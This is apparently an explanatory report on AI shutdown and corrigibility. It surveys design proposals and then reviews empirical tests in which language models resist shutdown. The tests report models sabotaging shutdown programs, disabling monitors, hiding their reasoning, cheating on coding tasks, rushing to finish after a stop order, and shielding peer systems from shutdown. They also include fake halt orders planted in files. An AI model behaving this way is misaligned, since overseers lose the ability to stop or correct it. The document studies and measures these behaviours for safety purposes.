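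In 2017 Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind tested the idea in a gridworld, a simple game in which an agent moves between squares. One square could stop the agent unless it had first taken a detour to press a button that disabled the interruption. Thornley and colleagues report that Rainbow, a method based on Q-learning, allowed the interruption, while A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to resist it. Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the probability of each action. Developers commonly use them to train language models, so the Q-learning result doesn't apply to those models.

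*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) points out that the theory of safe interruptibility leaves the agent and the shutdown signal out of the world it describes. A capable Heron could read about its off-switch and work out what pressing it would do, even if nobody had ever interrupted it. Safe interruptibility keeps an agent from learning a bad habit from interruptions, but it doesn't remove a reason to resist that the agent works out for itself.

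### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes an agent with incomplete preferences. The rule, "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", has two parts:

1. The agent has preferences between many pairs of runs that last equally long.
2. The agent has no preference between any two runs of different lengths.

"Preference" here describes choices. Heron prefers an option if it always picks that option, and lacks a preference if it picks at random. In the earlier example of 36 pairs of short and long runs, an agent with complete preferences could be indifferent between the two runs in at most six pairs. Under Thornley's rule, Heron lacks a preference in all 36, and adding facts to one of the runs doesn't change that.

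Thornley argues that Heron would not toss a coin to decide whether to resist shutdown, because a competent agent is never certain how long it will run and resisting only changes the odds. In Thornley's example, adapted to facts instead of paperclips, Heron can allow a shutdown or spend some effort resisting it.

| Heron's choice | Short run | Long run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 fact (90% likely) | 3 facts (10% likely) | 1.2 |
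| Resist | 0 facts (10% likely) | 2 facts (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the expected number of facts resists shutdown, because it expects 1.8 facts if it resists and 1.2 if it doesn't. Heron compares the options separately for each run length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more fact than resisting in both a short run (1 against 0) and a long run (3 against 2). Resisting makes a long run more likely, but Heron doesn't prefer long runs, so it allows the shutdown.

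The general proof adds a few conditions that Thornley expects competent agents to meet. The main one is that an agent won't give up anything to shift the odds between outcomes if it has no preference between them. Thornley compares this to a shop that picks a free ice cream by spinning a wheel. A customer who likes all the flavours equally won't bribe the seller to rig it. Such an agent never gives up anything to change how long it runs, a property Thornley calls Neutrality. It therefore never resists shutdown when resisting means giving something up, and resisting nearly always uses some time, energy or computing power.

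The result holds even if Heron has learned a bad goal, as long as it doesn't value resisting shutdown for its own sake. This is an advantage over the off-switch game, where the agent has to want roughly what people want.

### Where same-length preferences fail

Heron could block its off-switch by accident. Thornley imagines an agent that builds a paperclip factory on top of the button because that is the most convenient site. Several off-switches would reduce this risk, since the agent is unlikely to cover them all by chance.

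The case is harder if Heron would learn about its own power by surviving. Suppose that if Heron resists shutdown and survives, it learns that it can find 10 facts in the second step. Allowing shutdown is still better in a short run, but resisting is now better in a long one (10 facts against 3), so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Thornley argues that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so Heron would make only a feeble attempt. In Thornley's numbers, this raises its chance of a long run from 10% to 10.01%. But a low-effort attempt could have a much larger effect if, for example, the agent could block a shutdown with one well-chosen command.

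The rule also doesn't stop Heron from creating agents that resist shutdown. Thornley expects exact copies of Heron to share its preferences, and thinks Heron wouldn't give anything up to hide the creation of different agents, so people could probably catch it doing so, though this isn't guaranteed.

The design can also reduce performance. To make the agent useful, Thornley extends Neutrality so that the agent adds up its results across all possible run lengths, ignoring how likely each one is. Suppose Heron can earn a customer $1 now, or invest and earn $3 at the next step if it is still running. The first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 across the short and long runs, and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so Heron invests. If it has a 99% chance of reaching the next step, this is sensible and earns $2.97 on average. If the chance is 1%, Heron still invests and earns 3 cents on average instead of $1.

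In a related objection, Hudson argues that such an agent acts as if it were certain to survive a shutdown command, even when the chance is tiny. It might not resist the command, but it could keep planning for afterwards.

### Training an agent to choose at random

To teach these preferences, Thornley and colleagues use a reward scheme called DReST. The agent plays the same game many times without remembering earlier rounds, and earns less for choosing a length it has already chosen often:

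reward = λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × (coins collected ÷ most coins available at that length)

Here *i* is the round number, *N* is how often the agent has already chosen that length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and λ is a number below 1. With λ at 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long run twice has its next reward multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses the long run again, or by 1.11 if it switches. The agent can't alternate because it can't remember its choices. Thornley and colleagues proved that, under their reward, its best policy is to choose each length half the time and then collect as many coins as possible.

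The first tests of DReST used nine small gridworlds and agents simple enough to store their behaviour in a table. In the main gridworld, a run ended after four moves unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. The best coin within reach was worth 2 if the agent didn't press the button and 3 if it did. After 131,072 rounds of training, agents with an ordinary reward pressed the button nearly every time. DReST agents pressed it about half the time, collected the best coin in either case, and learned about as quickly as the ordinary agents.

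Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) moved to neural networks in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* and tested their agents in gridworlds not used in training. These agents scored 11% higher on usefulness than ordinary agents when both were trained with a method called PPO, and 18% higher with A2C. This surprised the researchers, who suspect that random choice kept their agents from memorising the training worlds. The ordinary agents still did better in the worlds they had trained on.

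These scores partly hide the loss in performance because, as Thorstad notes, they are relative to the length of the run. In the first gridworld, an ordinary agent collects coins worth 3 every time, while a DReST agent collects 3 half the time and 2 the other half. The DReST agent averages 2.5, or 17% less, yet both agents get the top score for usefulness. Thornley would answer that agents in the real world won't choose between guaranteed run lengths, so they won't lose coins this way. Nobody has yet tested that on a complex task.

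*Towards Shutdownable Agents: Generalizing Stochastic Choice*, the team's updated account, covers two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained them on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts, each offering two short runs and two long runs, with one good and one bad option at each length. They then tested the models on 500 new prompts of the same kind and on 500 others in which the model could accept a lower score at every length to make a longer run more likely.

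| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing a long run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Chance of paying to delay shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0% |

The second row matters most because the training prompts never offered the models a chance to give something up to delay shutdown. Their training carried over to this new choice, since random answers would have put both rows near 50%. But Thornley's proof concerns an agent that never makes this trade, and these models still gave it a probability of 23% to 30%.

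In further checks, Qwen would delay shutdown when delay improved its score at every length, as the theory predicts. Llama had become less likely to do so even in that case, so it may have learned to avoid influencing shutdown in general. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model influenced a human overseer 91% of the time before training and 47% after.

All of these prompts included the odds and the scores, but an agent doing office work has to notice for itself that an action would delay its shutdown. The team plans to test that kind of agent next.

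### Ranked safety rewards

Nayebi responds to the no-go result about single rewards by splitting Heron's reward into five parts and giving the safety parts much larger weights. The table shows example weights that meet Nayebi's conditions when the task reward is between −10 and 10.

| Rank | What Heron gets reward for | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waiting for a person's approval before acting | 44 |
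| 2 | Leaving the off-switch as likely to work as before | 23 |
| 3 | Telling the truth | 22 |
| 4 | Avoiding irreversible effects | 21 |
| 5 | Doing the task | 1 |

If Heron acts without approval, its deference score falls from +1 to −1, which lowers its total reward by 2 × 44 = 88. The most it could gain from truthfulness, caution and the task is 44 + 21 + 20 = 85, so it waits. These weights are based on the assumption that an irreversible action reduces the caution reward by a full point. If the penalty is smaller, the gaps between the weights must be wider.

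Nayebi proved that, for a single decision, the best policy waits for approval, leaves the off switch alone, tells the truth and does the task as well as those rules allow. If people reliably stop harmful plans and shutting down is not harmful on average, the expected result for people is not negative.

A trained model would only approximate these rewards, so Nayebi also bounds the chance of failure. With the weights above, the bound is (1/3 + 1/3 + 1) × (planning error + 4 × reward error). A planning error of 0.02 and a reward error of 0.01 give a bound of 10%. Wider gaps lower the bound, but larger weights can magnify mistakes in the learned rewards.

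The guarantee for longer tasks is weak. Each safety margin must exceed 2*M*γ/(1 − γ), where *M* is the most reward available in one step and γ is the value Heron puts on a reward one step later, relative to the same reward now. The margin for caution is always smaller than the caution weight, and the required gaps make *M* more than 4.5 times that weight, so the condition fails unless γ is below 0.1. An agent that valued the next step's reward at less than a tenth of the same reward now would be useless for a week-long project. Even when the condition holds, the bound multiplies the errors by more than a billion over ten steps.

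The reward for preserving the switch penalises any change in the chance that the switch works, including an improvement. If the switch is already broken, Heron loses reward by repairing it, which is the opposite of what Soares and colleagues wanted.

Requiring approval also takes staff time. If a nurse spent ten seconds approving each of the hospital's 2,000 daily messages, the work would take more than five and a half hours a day. The nurse could approve messages in batches, but would then know less about each one.

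The result that new agents obey depends on Nayebi's assumption that they inherit all five rewards. If an attacker rewrites the rewards, no general method can decide whether the altered agent will ever misbehave, because such a method would also solve the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. Checking whether the agent misbehaves within a limited number of steps is feasible. Nayebi suggests ways to measure each reward in a language model but reports no experiments.

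### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson starts with any ordinary goal and turns it into one that accepts updates, including shutdown. The method begins, oddly, by letting the agent refuse updates for free. An agent that can simply refuse has no reason to pay for a more elaborate way of blocking them. Training then makes refusal the worse choice:

1. Estimate how well each action would serve the original goal if Heron refused all updates.
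2. Pay Heron that estimate as soon as it chooses the action, whether or not it refuses.
3. Add a small bonus for accepting updates.
4. Give Heron no reason to care about later rewards.

The new reward is *Q*(*s*, *a*, refuse) + δ if Heron accepts and *Q*(*s*, *a*, refuse) if it doesn't, where *Q* is the estimated long-term value of action *a* in situation *s* and δ is the bonus.

Suppose Heron's job is worth 10 if it goes straight to work, with a 50% chance of a shutdown request on the way. It can also take a detour that disables the requests and lowers the value of the job to 9. With a bonus of 0.5, the values are:

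| Heron's choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to work, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight to work, accept requests | 5 | 10.5 |
| Take the detour, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Take the detour, accept requests | 9 | 9.5 |

The original Heron refuses shutdown requests, and if engineers only banned refusal, it would take the detour. The transformed Heron goes straight to work and accepts any shutdown request. Its reward already includes the future value of the work, so it loses nothing by being shut down.

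Hudson proved that this works for any goal that doesn't include its own survival, and that it doesn't reduce performance until someone sends an update. The proof assumes that an action has the same effects whichever goal Heron has, so that the performance comparison is fair. The agent must also have learned the transformed goal, and getting an agent to learn the intended goal is the usual difficulty with training.

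Heron has no reason to give up anything to damage the update channel, but it also has no reason to avoid damaging it when it loses nothing by doing so. Hudson therefore advises ensuring that any disruption leaves Heron at least slightly worse off. An extended version penalises Heron for creating agents that resist updates. This version assumes that designers can list the actions that would create such agents, which is hard when an agent can write and run its own software.

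Hudson tested the design in a version of the DeepMind gridworld, where a square on the way to the goal triggered a shutdown request 90% of the time. Over 64 training runs per method, transformed agents shut down in 89% of cases in one setting and 92% in another, about as often as possible. No other method reached 10%. Agents that couldn't refuse shutdown requests pressed the button that disabled such requests in 62.5% and 79.7% of cases. When no shutdown request was possible, the transformed agents always reached their goal.

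A later experiment gave three much larger language models (Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo) coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Hudson warned them that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the models knew how to disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time if the prompt gave them the ordinary goal of passing the tests, and 1% of the time if it gave them the transformed goal. Attempts to hide their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%.

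The models still tried to cheat about 92% of the time with the transformed goal. This fits the design, which makes an agent accept correction without making it behave well beforehand. But Hudson described the goal in a prompt rather than training the models to have it. The experiment may mainly show that these models follow instructions, and a model that had learned a different goal might ignore the prompt.

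### How the five compare

| Design | Obeys? | Leaves the switch alone? | Keeps it working? | Avoids creating agents that resist? | Remains useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Yes, if the compensation is exact | Mostly, but may gamble on its use | No | No | Yes, but doesn't prepare for shutdown |
| Safe interruptibility | Yes, because engineers force the stop | Doesn't learn to avoid it, but could still plan to | No | Not covered | Yes, after enough learning |
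| Same-length preferences | Allows shutdown if resisting has a cost | In theory; the trained models still sometimes paid for delay | May block it by accident | No guarantee | Probably, but ignores the odds of shutdown |
| Ranked safety rewards | Yes, for single decisions | Yes, for single decisions | Won't damage it, but has a reason not to repair it | Only if they inherit the rewards | Only with approval for each action |
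| Corrigibility transformation | Yes | Yes, if tampering costs something | Has no reason to repair it | Yes, if designers can list the actions that create them | Yes, until someone sends an update |

The corrigibility transformation has the best combination of theory and results, though it has been tested in training only in gridworlds. Same-length preferences have better evidence from trained language models. None of the five designs gives Heron a good reason to repair a broken switch, so people would still have to inspect the switch themselves.

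### Use in frontier models

None of these studies reports using its design to train a frontier model. A company could have tried one privately, but the published training runs involve gridworld agents and language models with up to about eight billion parameters.

DReST would probably be the easiest to add to existing training. It needs many attempts at the same task, which some training methods for language models already use, and Cullen and colleagues adapted one of them. But 32 attempts at a week-long software project would take a lot of compute, and engineers would need at least a rough estimate of the best possible result for each run length. Hudson's method needs a critic, a part of the model that predicts future reward, which the training method Cullen and colleagues adapted doesn't have.

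A developer that used either design would also have to keep it working through later training. If customers reward Heron for finishing long projects, further training on that reward could bring back a preference for longer runs. The developer would need to repeat the shutdown tests on each new version, including on tasks where Heron could delay a shutdown without anyone pointing that out.

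## Whether current models accept shutdown

Since 2025, researchers have run tens of thousands of shutdown tests on language models, and the models stopped in most of them. Models kept working mainly when they had an unfinished task and nobody had made clear that stopping took priority, or when they treated the order as possibly fake.

### How a shutdown test works

A tester gives Heron a task. Partway through, Heron receives some notice, such as an on-screen warning or a message from its user, that someone is about to stop it. The tester leaves Heron an alternative to stopping, such as continuing to work or interfering with the program that will shut it down, and scores what Heron does.

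| What Heron does | What might explain it | What would help to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | Obedience, or recognition of a test | Give the order during ordinary work |
| Saves or submits its work, then stops | It read the order as a deadline | Give the order after the work is finished |
| Carries on | It missed the order, distrusted it, or ranked the task higher | Give it a way to check who sent the order |
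| Interferes with the shutdown program | It is trying to finish, treats the warning as a puzzle, or values its own survival | Remove the unfinished task, or threaten to replace the model |

Test results also depend on the scoring. If testers count anything except an immediate stop as a failure, a model that pauses to save a file gets the same score as one that sabotages the shutdown switch.

Some tests score only what a model says. The grading instructions in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) count pleading, bargaining and asking for a backup as resistance, even when politely worded. A model might plead and still let itself be shut down, so these scores should be reported separately from scores for interfering with shutdown. They are still useful, because a plea could persuade the engineer responsible for the shutdown to call it off.

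### The arithmetic test

The best-known experiment is by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. They reported it in September 2025 in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, which *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2026.

In Palisade's test, a model in a sandbox has to solve a few arithmetic problems and submit the answers. After some of the problems, a warning says that the machine will shut down when the model requests the next one. The model can request it anyway and lose its chance to finish, or it can interfere with the shutdown program. Palisade counted interference only when it succeeded.

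OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from spring 2025, interfered with shutdown in 23.4% of 1,000 runs, although its instructions told it to allow shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a one-week project that repeated this condition and found interference in about 15 of 100 runs. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in twenty, so the replication supports the finding that the model interferes but leaves the exact rate uncertain.

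Palisade also found that models interfered more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, than when it was in the user's message. This is awkward for companies, which would naturally put such a rule in the system prompt.

### Confused or determined

Researchers at Google DeepMind offered the less alarming explanation that the model had received two incompatible instructions, to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown, with no clear priority between them. They ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, another 2025 model, 1,000 times per condition, using the strict scoring.

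| Condition | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but the order comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7% looks worse than it is, because many of the failures were attempts to submit early or save results. The last two rows are good evidence against a strong survival drive. A model with such a drive should have resisted most when it faced replacement, and finishing some arithmetic should not have made it willing to stop.

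Gemini's written reasoning also suggested confusion. In 89% of the failures that occurred despite the instruction to allow shutdown, its reasoning raised the possibility that the warning was part of the challenge. This suspicion may lead a model to treat shutdown as another problem to solve.

DeepMind's clearest wording also eliminated resistance by o4-mini and by o3, an OpenAI model that had often interfered in Palisade's test. BlueDot's replication found no resistance in 100 runs with similar wording. Zero failures in 100 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with about 0.3%. If a company had to stop 10,000 copies of Heron, a 0.3% failure rate would mean about 30 copies resisted.

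Palisade and DeepMind disagree less than their headlines suggest. Palisade never claimed that the models had a general drive to survive, and its researchers agree that the models interfered with shutdown largely because they were trying to complete the task. But some models still interfered when Palisade gave them clearer instructions. When DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's wording in their set-up, it worked less well than their own wording. So developers can probably find wording that works in a given test, but they can't easily predict what it will be.

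"Confusion" may also be the wrong explanation, because the instruction that o4-mini disobeyed explicitly covered the case where the task was incomplete. A model could understand such an instruction and still give the task more weight until someone added a stronger rule. Adding that rule would produce the same improvement as clearing up a misunderstanding, so DeepMind's results can't distinguish between the two explanations. Both are consistent with the theory of shutdown, in which unfinished work alone gives an agent a reason to resist.

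If Heron resists shutdown only because of the task in its instructions, the developer can add a rule that gives shutdown priority over the task. A model that had acquired a lasting goal in training might follow that rule only when doing so suited the goal. The arithmetic test doesn't measure whether a model has such a goal.

### The same contrast in DeepSeek's models

The wording of instructions still made a large difference in October 2026. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety group, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash without funding or special access from its developer. The model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests when it received only a warning, and in 2% when it was explicitly told to allow shutdown.

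Clear instructions didn't always work, though. In a separate long task, the same model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although its instructions forbade interfering with that program. Fangcun's researchers concluded that the model's "drive to finish the job can still override caution".

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the model interfered with shutdown in 40% of relevant cases without extra guardrails and in 12% with them. DeepSeek commissioned the work but had no say over its findings. DeepSeek can apply guardrails to the service it runs, but people who download the weights can run the model without them.

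The 39% and 40% figures come from different models and different evaluations, so they don't measure the same thing. Both groups also found that the models often appeared to recognise the tests, and Concordia AI urged caution about its shutdown results for this reason.

### Interrupting recorded work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tried to make shutdown tests broader and harder to recognise. Thornley is one of the researchers. Their method, released in October, turns a record of almost any agent's work into a test:

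1. Take a record of an agent working on a task.
2. Cut it off at a randomly chosen point.
3. Insert a shutdown request.
4. Show the model everything up to that point and score what it does next.

The researchers used six requests. One was a plain "Stop now, please", and others mentioned a cancelled task, a production outage or a nearly exhausted computing budget. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check the digital signature, which showed whether the request came from a trusted operator. The researchers blocked any commands the model issued.

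The study used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software projects), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions with real developers). Combining these with seven models, six requests and ten interruption points gave 63,000 planned tests. The table shows the percentage of tests in which the model postponed, refused or tried to carry on working.

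| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

These rates are much lower than in the arithmetic test, but the tests differ too much to show that models have improved. The models Palisade tested could tamper with the shutdown program, while these models received a direct order and an easy way to obey it. The same difference may explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro looks much safer here than in Concordia AI's assessment, though the two teams may also have used different versions of the model.

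How often a model resisted shutdown in one setting poorly predicted how often it did in another. Qwen resisted 13 times as often on Terminal-Bench as on SWE-bench, so a company that had tested it only on software bugs would have badly underestimated how often it could resist.

### What the signature check changed

The researchers also ran the two benchmarks without a trusted operator or a signature check. They report far higher resistance on Terminal-Bench in these runs, at 47.5% for Qwen and 23% for Fable. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. With the check available, an empty or garbled reply counted as no decision, but without it, any reply that did not register a stop counted as resistance.

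A fairer comparison uses the percentage of Terminal-Bench requests that did not produce a registered stop, whatever the reason.

| Model | With signature check | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9 | 29.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.1 | 23.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3 | 3.7 |

On this measure, failures average about 10% with the check and 17% without it. The check still seems to help six of the seven models, but DeepSeek did much worse with it, perhaps because it mishandled the more complicated reply format. These failures would matter to an operator trying to stop an agent in an emergency, even if the model wasn't resisting.

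Models didn't always obey a request after receiving confirmation that it was genuine. In SWE-chat, 61% of the resisting replies came after such confirmation. Some of these replies look like clerical errors, because the model agreed to stop but chose "postpone". That pattern accounted for almost half of the classified resistance to the plain request "Stop now, please" in SWE-chat, and nearly all of it came from Qwen.

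### Orders from the wrong person

A model that obeys every stop request is easy for an attacker to switch off. To test for this weakness, the researchers hid a fake emergency halt in files and search results that the agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks. There was no signature check, and the right response was to keep working.

Gemini stopped for 26 of 32 fake shutdown requests, Grok for 15, GPT-5.6 Sol for 12, Fable for one and Qwen for none. Biyani and colleagues conclude that without a way to check the source, agents trade obeying fake requests for ignoring real ones, or the reverse.

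The fake shutdown orders all used the text of a halt ordered by a human overseer. When that text arrived as a genuine request, Kimi and DeepSeek obeyed it in all 50 tests, but each stopped for only five of the 32 fakes. Fable obeyed 48 of 50 genuine requests. These models could apparently often distinguish an order from a sentence in a file, even without a signature. A signature is still worth having, because the numbers are small and a cleverer forgery might fool the models.

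### Why agents kept working

*ShutdownMod* is relevant to three of the four factors proposed in the theory: trust in the person giving the order, the value of the work, and how much of the work is left.

Trust had the clearest effect. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of resisting replies described the request as suspicious. Most of these replies came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check in these cases. Qwen resisted 21.6% of requests near the start of a task and 2.9% near the end, largely because it expressed suspicion less often later.

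The value of the work probably mattered as well. With the check available, models in all three collections resisted least when the request said the task had been cancelled, at rates between 0.3% and 1.1%. An agent trying to produce a result has little reason to continue once nobody wants it. But the requests differed in other ways too, and without the check, models complied most when an overseer ordered the halt.

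The amount of work left had no consistent effect on resistance. It rose from 0.3% at the start of SWE-bench tasks to 1.2% at the end, where models more often replied that they were nearly finished. Resistance fell towards the end of Terminal-Bench tasks and stayed roughly level in SWE-chat.

Some models responded to an order to stop by rushing to finish their task. One request told the agent that it had used 95% of its budget and must terminate immediately. Kimi replied, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Without the signature check, Fable failed to stop for 35 of 50 such requests on Terminal-Bench, although it had one of the best records overall. A company could avoid some of this by keeping budget figures out of its stop orders.

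These explanations come from the models' own replies and may not identify what caused the behaviour. In just over half of the SWE-bench replies where a model resisted, it gave no reason.

### When one model can switch off another

Companies increasingly use one AI system to monitor another, so shutdown can depend on whether the monitor will stop the agent, as well as on whether the agent complies. AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026) describes a study from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford in which agents had to supervise a second system and switch it off if necessary. The agents tried to prevent the other system's shutdown in 38.3% of cases. One agent likened shutdown to murder if it would destroy data tied to the other system's memory or identity.

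University of California researchers call this "peer preservation". According to Fortune (2026), they suggest the models may be copying human patterns of protecting others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. A monitor that protects its partner isn't trying to finish a task of its own, so the explanation for the arithmetic test may not apply here. The 38.3% figure also doesn't measure how often a model resists its own shutdown. It does give companies a reason to use a simple program for the final stop, since such a program doesn't judge whether the other system deserves to keep running.

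### Whether newer models do better

Biyani and colleagues gave 19 models the same plain request to stop, without a signature check, once on each of 50 SWE-bench tasks. This allows some comparisons between models from the same company.

| Developer | Percentage that did not stop |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.5: 8; Opus 4.8: 0; Opus 5: 0; Sonnet 5: 44; Fable 5: 0 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6: 16; Kimi K3: 4 |
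| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 0; GPT-5.6 Terra: 2; GPT-5.6 Sol: 0 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 9B: 78; Qwen 3.8 27B: 6 |

Later models mostly did better, but with 50 tests per model, Kimi's drop from eight failures to two could be chance. Qwen's improvement is too large to be chance, but the newer model is also three times the size. Sonnet 5 failed 22 times while other recent Anthropic models didn't fail once, so a new model from a developer with good results still needs its own test.

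Models responded differently to identical requests, which suggests that training matters, but none of these comparisons identifies which part of training. Better evidence comes from Thornley's team, which trained small Qwen and Llama models to choose run lengths at random and found that this made them less willing to delay a shutdown.

### From a test to ordinary use

Models may obey more reliably in a test than in real use if they recognise the test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average estimate was 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.97 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 that the same two models gave a separate set of transcripts from real use. These estimates don't show what the tested models recognised. Still, it's encouraging that Gemini, Grok, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable never resisted in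 SWE-chat, the most realistic of the three collections.

Each of those four faced about 3,000 requests there. If the requests were independent, zero failures would mean a true failure rate below roughly 0.1%. But the requests came from only 50 sessions, all software work, so the uncertainty is greater. Nobody knows whether the result would carry over to Heron sorting messages in a hospital.

*ShutdownMod* also tests only what an agent does after a shutdown order arrives. An agent that persuaded its operator never to give the order would get a perfect score. So would an agent that did its damage first, as OpenAI's agents did in July before anyone told them to stop. A good shutdown score also does little to settle how risky a model is. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, the successor to one of the most obedient models in the study, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from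 misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

A developer could get better evidence by sending signed stop orders to a random sample of real sessions, with customers' consent, and resuming the work afterwards. If one session in a thousand would ignore the order, a sample of about 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one such session. Engineers would need a way to cut off inference from outside whenever an agent refused.
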